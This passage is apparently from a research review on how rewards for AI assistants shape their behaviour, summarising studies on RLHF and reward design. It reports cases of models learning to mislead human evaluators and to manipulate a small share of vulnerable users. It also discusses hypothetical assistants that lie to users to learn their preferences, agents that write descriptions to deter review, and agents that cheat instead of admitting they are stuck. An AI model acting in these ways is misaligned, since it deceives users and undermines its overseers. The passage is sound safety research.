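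But even this assistant sometimes does best by *observation interference*. This means choosing an action that gives the user a less informative view than another action with the same effect on the state and the immediate reward. One view is less informative than another if someone could produce it by blurring the other without knowing the state.

An assistant may interfere to pass on private information. Suppose the user picks a software version from a list of four, and only the assistant knows that just one is compatible with the rest of the system. It can't send messages, but it can remove items from the list. A user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant removes the three incompatible versions.

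The assistant still has this reason to interfere even if the user acts optimally. The reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or can tell the user everything it knows with no effort on either side. Real messages take effort to read and users can misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even for assistants that can send text.

The example is consistent with the standard theorem that free information never makes a single decision maker worse off, because they can always ignore it. The user can learn from the assistant's choice of what to remove as well as from the list itself, so a user who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, taking account of what the user can infer from knowing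 the policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference. If the assistant switches from a policy that interferes to a more informative one, the user can ignore the extra information, so the pair does no worse.

An assistant may also interfere to learn what the user prefers. Suppose a user must choose between two computers that differ only in processor brand, which matters little to her. She cares much more about whether a computer is built for graphics processing, and the assistant will later have to make that choice for her. It can falsely present one of the two computers as a graphics machine and see which she picks.

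Suppose the right brand is worth 1 to the user and the right type of computer is worth 10. Because of the false description, she gets her preferred brand only half the time, an average loss of 0.5. But the assistant then always chooses the right type later, instead of half the time, an average gain of 5. This trick works by giving the user a false belief, whereas the exaggerated tilt indicator in the lander game was at least meant to give the player a true one.

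This reason disappears if the user can state her preference. It also disappears if she plays optimally, because she could use her choice of computer as a code for the preference that matters. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because both sides would have to agree on the code and she would have to ignore which computer she actually likes better. Asking her directly seems much more sensible, although they point out that this becomes tiresome if the assistant has many decisions to make.

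The last reason is that users choose noisily. Suppose one of two settings is better by 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual gives the exact difference, and a summary identifies only the better setting. The summary can work better for the same reason as in Bloedel and Segal's model. At the noise level Emmons and colleagues use, the average loss is 0.138 with the manual and 0.072 with the summary.

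The summary helps here even if neither side has private information, but a user who always picked the better setting wouldn't need it. As before, the advantage reverses if the user makes many more mistakes. Because mistakes in this model depend only on the perceived stakes, the example doesn't show that long documents confuse people.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products, with the user and the assistant each knowing different things about a product's value. When the assistant had no private information, hiding the user's information always lowered the average result. The more the assistant knew, the more it could usefully hide, until the user lost too much information. If the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as much as it could, in effect choosing for the user.

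### When the assistant can change what the user wants

The models so far assume that the user's values stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward depend on the user's mental state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets the assistant change that state.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first theory at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. If the assistant adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is 0 after the second theory and 100 after the third. Before he is converted, Bob would never want to see any of this material, but afterward he always would.

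A complete log would fix the software examples but not this one, because the converted Bob could know everything the assistant did and still approve. At the pump, an assistant could raise its ratings by persuading the operator that a small leak is nothing to worry about, which may be easier than fixing the leak.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count.

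| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The assistant gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | The assistant can lock in preferences the user would have outgrown |
| The user's as it would have developed without the assistant | The assistant gets no credit for helping the user develop further |
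| The user's at each moment, with no influence on its development allowed | The assistant may be able to do almost nothing |
| The user's for the next step only | The assistant ignores long-term harm and becomes less capable |
| One version of the user's that the designer considers correct | The designer has to make a contestable moral choice |
| Every version the user could come to hold, each of which must rate the assistant at least as good as no assistant | Doing nothing may be the only option |

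RLHF for language models resembles the second row, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Using the user's initial preferences doesn't rule out influence either, though it seems safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He does and hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

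Changing how far ahead the assistant plans isn't a reliable fix. A short horizon leaves the assistant no time to benefit from converting Bob, but it also favours clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces trust later.

These small examples show that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule works in every case, though they note that people help one another acceptably without one. The pump is an easier case than most because a wrecked pump costs the owner the same amount whatever the operator believes. A reward based on that loss gives the assistant less reason to change the operator's mind than a reward based on ratings does.

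### Do language models learn to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training of this kind makes people worse at judging a model's answers. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program and ten students had ten minutes to check it. The researchers rewarded the models during training with stand-ins for human approval, and measured how often people approved wrong answers before and after training.

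| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward learned from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward learned from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators put in no less effort; in the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. On the story questions, the model became better at inventing convincing evidence.

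In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what these results show. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the story. The model being trained could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so training could reward little except how right an answer sounded.

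Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on chat preferences with a newer model, the full stories and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Access to the full stories therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the prompt may have helped remove that pattern.

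Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people or rerun the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models therefore still stands, but it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give both models the text they need. Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. That fairly describes a judge who can't check the facts, but the assistant in Lang and colleagues' model knows what happened, whereas the model in the original study usually didn't know the answer either.

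The experiments also provide some evidence about remedies. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This helps where someone can check the answers, but developers are most tempted to reward approval where nobody can. They also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code, but this one did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

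Feedback from the users themselves may be riskier than feedback from paid evaluators. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for it has already led deployed systems to mislead people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned manipulation and deception. (Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues, so the critique doesn't come from someone who dismisses the risk.)

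Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. Average ratings and spot checks could miss manipulation that affects so few users. If 2 percent of real users were vulnerable, a designer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

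## Rewarding written answers and reports

Training on people's ratings can make answers longer than anyone needs, which is a more ordinary side effect than manipulation. A language-model assistant acts mainly by writing, so its reward should account for the effort of reading its answers as well as their content. But learned rewards have often been higher for longer answers, and the usual corrections cause other problems.

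### How a learned reward comes to favour length

The reward model in RLHF gives each answer a score r that predicts people's choices between pairs. The usual formula is

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the pump's operators compare pairs of shift reports, one always 100 words longer than the other. They prefer the longer one 65 percent of the time because it more often contains a fact they need. A reward model can fit these choices just by adding 0.62 points per 100 words. An assistant trained on this score can gain 1.86 points by adding 300 words of filler to any report, even though the comparisons didn't test whether operators like filler. The formula predicts that 87 percent of operators would prefer the padded version.

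When an assistant is rewarded for written answers and reports, it can earn reward for filler that tells the operator nothing. An assistant rewarded for matching the operator's beliefs to the system's state also sends too much, but each of its messages has to bring those beliefs closer to the actual state.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises the early evidence that longer answers are scored higher. In 2023, researchers found that ordinary reward models had learned to give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't help. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that GPT-4, used in place of human judges, tended to favour the longer of two answers of similar quality. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a later analysis traced it mainly to longer answers containing more information. But GPT-4 also preferred long answers that were wrong.

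Some more recent reward models favour longer answers, while others favour shorter ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how often five of them preferred a correct answer to a school maths problem over an incorrect one of about 184 words. The correct answer came in a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477, and an unbiased model would do equally well with both. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

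Language models used as judges also differ in how much they favour padded answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured this preference on a scale where zero means no preference, and Llama scored +0.44 while Claude scored −0.12. Llama preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut short 88 percent of the time, and Claude did so 96 percent of the time. Llama therefore favoured padding even though it could usually distinguish a complete answer from an incomplete one. Because the bias varies between models, a designer has to measure it in the model that supplies the reward.

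### What the corrections lose

The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty for each *token*, the word or part of a word that language models process as a unit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with the reward

$$R=r-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
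|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Share of open factual questions answered correctly | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Scores on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so the model probably had not forgotten the facts.

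This may be partly because expressing doubt takes words, so removing a caveat avoids some of the penalty. Reward models also tend to score confident wording higher. Fein and colleagues found that their reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. In the pump example, "the valve is stuck" is shorter than "the valve looks stuck, but the pressure sensor may have failed", but an operator who gets only the short version might shut down a healthy pump. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

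Developers can also keep the reward unchanged and change how they compare models. One version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of answers, matches the lengths of the two answers so that a model can't win by writing more. But comparing two 400-word answers can't show that 40 words would have been enough. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, length-controlled benchmarks also don't measure whether a model has become more overconfident.

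A more ambitious correction tries to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues compared the model's internal activity for padded and concise versions of the same correct answer. The average difference gives a direction p, which they remove from the activity h before the model computes its score:

$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced the bias in both the older model and the newer ones, without making them less accurate on concise answers. It works well for maths because padding doesn't change the solution. In a shift report, extra words usually add some information, so pairs that differ only in length are harder to find.

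Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method that estimates how reward scores change with answer length and subtracts the trend. Across all questions together, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But the bias remained among answers to the same question, which are the answers an assistant has to choose between. After the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on general requests, while all five models favoured longer ones on maths problems.

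None of the 30 published reward corrections surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. To show that, researchers would have to optimise answers against the corrected reward, then check them for overconfidence and flattery as well as length and quality.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a reward with no length term. A model tries to reconstruct the user's request from the answer, and the reward rises as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. Off-topic filler makes the request harder to reconstruct, and answers didn't grow noticeably longer during training. On its own, such a reward could miss a false answer, because "the valve is working" suggests the same question as "the valve is stuck".

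### When a short answer takes longer to read

All these corrections use length to measure the reader's effort, and it is a poor measure. Suppose the assistant reports the stuck valve as "V3 F17". An operator who knows the codes understands this at once, but a new operator needs two minutes to look them up, which adds 10 to the loss from the shutdown. "The outlet valve is stuck, so shut the pump down" is a few tokens longer and takes a couple of seconds to read. A penalty on tokens favours the code for both operators. Counting clicks was a poor measure of effort in the same way, since the toolbar saved clicks but no time.

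A reward could instead depend on what happens after the person reads the answer. If the new operator has to ask what F17 means, a penalty on the length of the whole conversation would count both the question and the reply.

### CollabLLM's reward for a whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of this kind. Ordinary RLHF scores one reply at a time, which discourages a model from asking a question now in order to give a better answer later. Wu and colleagues score each reply by simulating what might follow:

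1. The assistant writes a possible reply.
2. Another language model, playing the user, responds to it, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. The program does this three times.
3. The program scores each of the three conversations and averages the scores.
4. Training makes replies with higher averages more likely.

The score for a conversation t is

$$R(t)=S(t)-\min\big(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens}(t),\,1\big)+J(t)$$

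S measures success at the task, such as whether the final code works. The middle term is a penalty, capped at 1, for everything the user has to read and write. J is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the assistant is.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other reply asks what the user needs. A judge that evaluated only the immediate reply preferred the code, but the question scored much higher in simulated conversations because it led to a correct program.

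Wu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on three tasks. These are the results of one version in conversations with simulated users:

| Task | Score before training | Score after | Assistant's tokens per conversation before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (similarity to a target article) | 32.2 | 36.8 | 2,490 | 2,000 |
| Coding (percent of tests passed) | 9.3 | 13.0 | 1,590 | 1,310 |
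| Maths (percent correct) | 11.0 | 16.5 | 3,400 | 2,370 |

The penalty probably explains only part of the reduction in text. For writing, λ was 0.0001, so saving 490 tokens raises the reward by only about 0.05. The separate engagement rating used to test the model rose from 0.46 to 0.92. If the rating in the reward rose by a similar amount, it added about nine times as much to the reward as the saving in text did. For maths, λ was 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens, and text beyond that doesn't increase it. The average maths conversation was longer than 2,000 tokens even after training.

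The researchers then asked 201 people recruited online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. People who used the trained assistant were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time than those who used the untrained one. They also spent 15.6 percent less time than people whose assistant had only been instructed to ask questions and be proactive. Some found that assistant repetitive. About 57 percent of people with the trained assistant rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39 percent of those with the untrained one.

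This is better evidence than the simulations because it measured time spent by real people. But participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether an assistant would have let them finish in three. Some users of the trained assistant complained that it asked for information they had already given. And the ratings measure approval, which training can raise without improving the work.

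### Simulated users as stand-ins for readers

CollabLLM's simulated user follows instructions to be vague at first, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. But it can see the complete target article. A real writer often doesn't know what the finished piece should look like, and may be confused in ways that someone with the answer can't easily imitate. The simulated user also doesn't get tired of reading, so the penalty on tokens has to substitute for a reader's impatience.

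Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of a small assistant with the same judges and method but different simulators. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. In a study modelled on CollabLLM's, 283 people then compared the assistants' replies side by side.

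People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one only 50.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1 percent of the time. Yet in simulation, the role-play training had raised the judges' score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. When the researchers paired the same assistant with the fine-tuned simulator, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5.

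Suh and colleagues got somewhat better results by giving the role-playing user varied personalities, such as an impatient person who expects quick answers. On a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained this way beat the untrained one 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for basic role-play and 68.4 percent for the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger language model to play the user made no significant difference. An instruction to be impatient probably doesn't reproduce the many ways real people lose patience.

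These results show that success with a role-playing user is weak evidence of success with people. They don't overturn CollabLLM's user study, since Suh and colleagues used a smaller assistant and a different reward. Even the fine-tuned simulator learns only from what people typed, so it can't learn from someone who skims an answer, misses the important line and leaves without replying. A few people in the study also found the assistant trained with this simulator too wordy.

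### Stating the user's belief before answering

CollabLLM's reward doesn't directly measure what the user believes, but a training experiment in *BASIS*, the benchmark with the missing software module, does. The paper examined real requests to coding assistants and found that 47 percent were incomplete or wrong for the task. The assistants noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1 percent of those cases.

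They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to write down what the user believes and a short profile of the user, covering things like expertise and preferences, before giving a solution. The reward was

$$r=0.25\,r_{\text{belief}}+0.25\,r_{\text{profile}}+0.4\,r_{\text{solution}}+0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

The first three terms score the belief, the profile and the solution, and the last rewards the required layout. Given ten turns of conversation, training raised the model's solution score from 25.7 to 33.7 out of 100 on software problems and from 28.5 to 38.7 on education. With no earlier conversation, it raised the software score only from 8.4 to 11.3.

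In a separate test, giving models the user's true belief or profile generally improved their solutions, while giving them another user's made the solutions worse on average. That is good evidence that the information itself helps. But language models wrote the users' beliefs and scored the answers, so it isn't clear how much real users would benefit.

The belief term rewards the assistant for knowing what the user believes, not for changing it. In the missing-module example, the assistant could switch to the right Python environment without comment, or switch and explain that the package had been installed all along. Both answers can receive the full belief reward, because that term scores the assistant's description of the user before the user has read the solution. The solution term may favour the explanation, since it depends partly on how well the answer handles the mismatch. But neither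 term measures what the user believes afterwards, and a user who got the silent fix may ask for the same pointless reinstallation next time.

If each term runs from 0 to 1, these weights give 0.6 to an assistant that describes the user perfectly but offers a useless solution, and only 0.5 to one that solves the problem but misjudges the user. The reward also has no penalty for length, so the useless answer could be very long.

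### Agents that work for hours and then report

An agent that works alone for hours may produce far more than anyone has time to check. Software companies already face this problem with *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer.

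The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers left written comments on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent.

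The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that careful reading didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, although a reviewer can read one carefully and still approve it without comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there is no clear sign that the lighter reviewing did damage. But reversals are a crude measure, and they miss faults that nobody has noticed. The study also covered a single company that had embraced AI, and the researchers can't separate the effect of AI on reviewing from everything else that changed there. Still, the company's target counted accepted pull requests and left out the work of reviewing them. An agent trained on the same number would get no reward for making its work easy to check.

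Public projects show a similar pattern. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing. People may also need more rounds to review AI-generated code than code written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 percent more rounds.

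AI can help reviewers too. In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 25 percent used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention. The results didn't suggest that this solves the problem of volume.

An agent's summary of its work matters more when people have less time to check that work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research linking agents' descriptions of their changes to how much reviewers engage and whether they accept the changes. The link may exist because good descriptions help reviewers see that a change is sound. But if acceptance is the reward, an agent could also learn to write descriptions that discourage a closer look.

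An agent can save the operator much of this reviewing by asking a question early. Suppose a question takes the operator two minutes to answer, while a wrong guess leads to a report that takes 20 minutes to read and reject. If we ignore any delay, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above 10 percent. In a short chat, where the user can correct a mistake in seconds, the same question might not be worth asking.

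Wu and colleagues' results show how hard this judgement is to train. On a set of questions from outside its training, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16 percent for the untrained model. But it also asked more often when it didn't need to, and answered only 72 percent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 percent.

Agents on long tasks may have the opposite problem. The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests that many training tasks have no simulated user for an agent to return to. The agent then never earns reward for admitting that it is stuck, so it learns to keep going, by cheating if necessary. Adding a few impossible tasks might not be enough. If the agent can always discover quickly in training that a task is impossible, it may learn to report failure early in a job but never after hours of work. The post describes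 these ideas as speculative and has no direct evidence about how companies simulate users. A developer could test them by giving an agent tasks that turn out to be impossible only after several hours, and recording whether it stops and says so.
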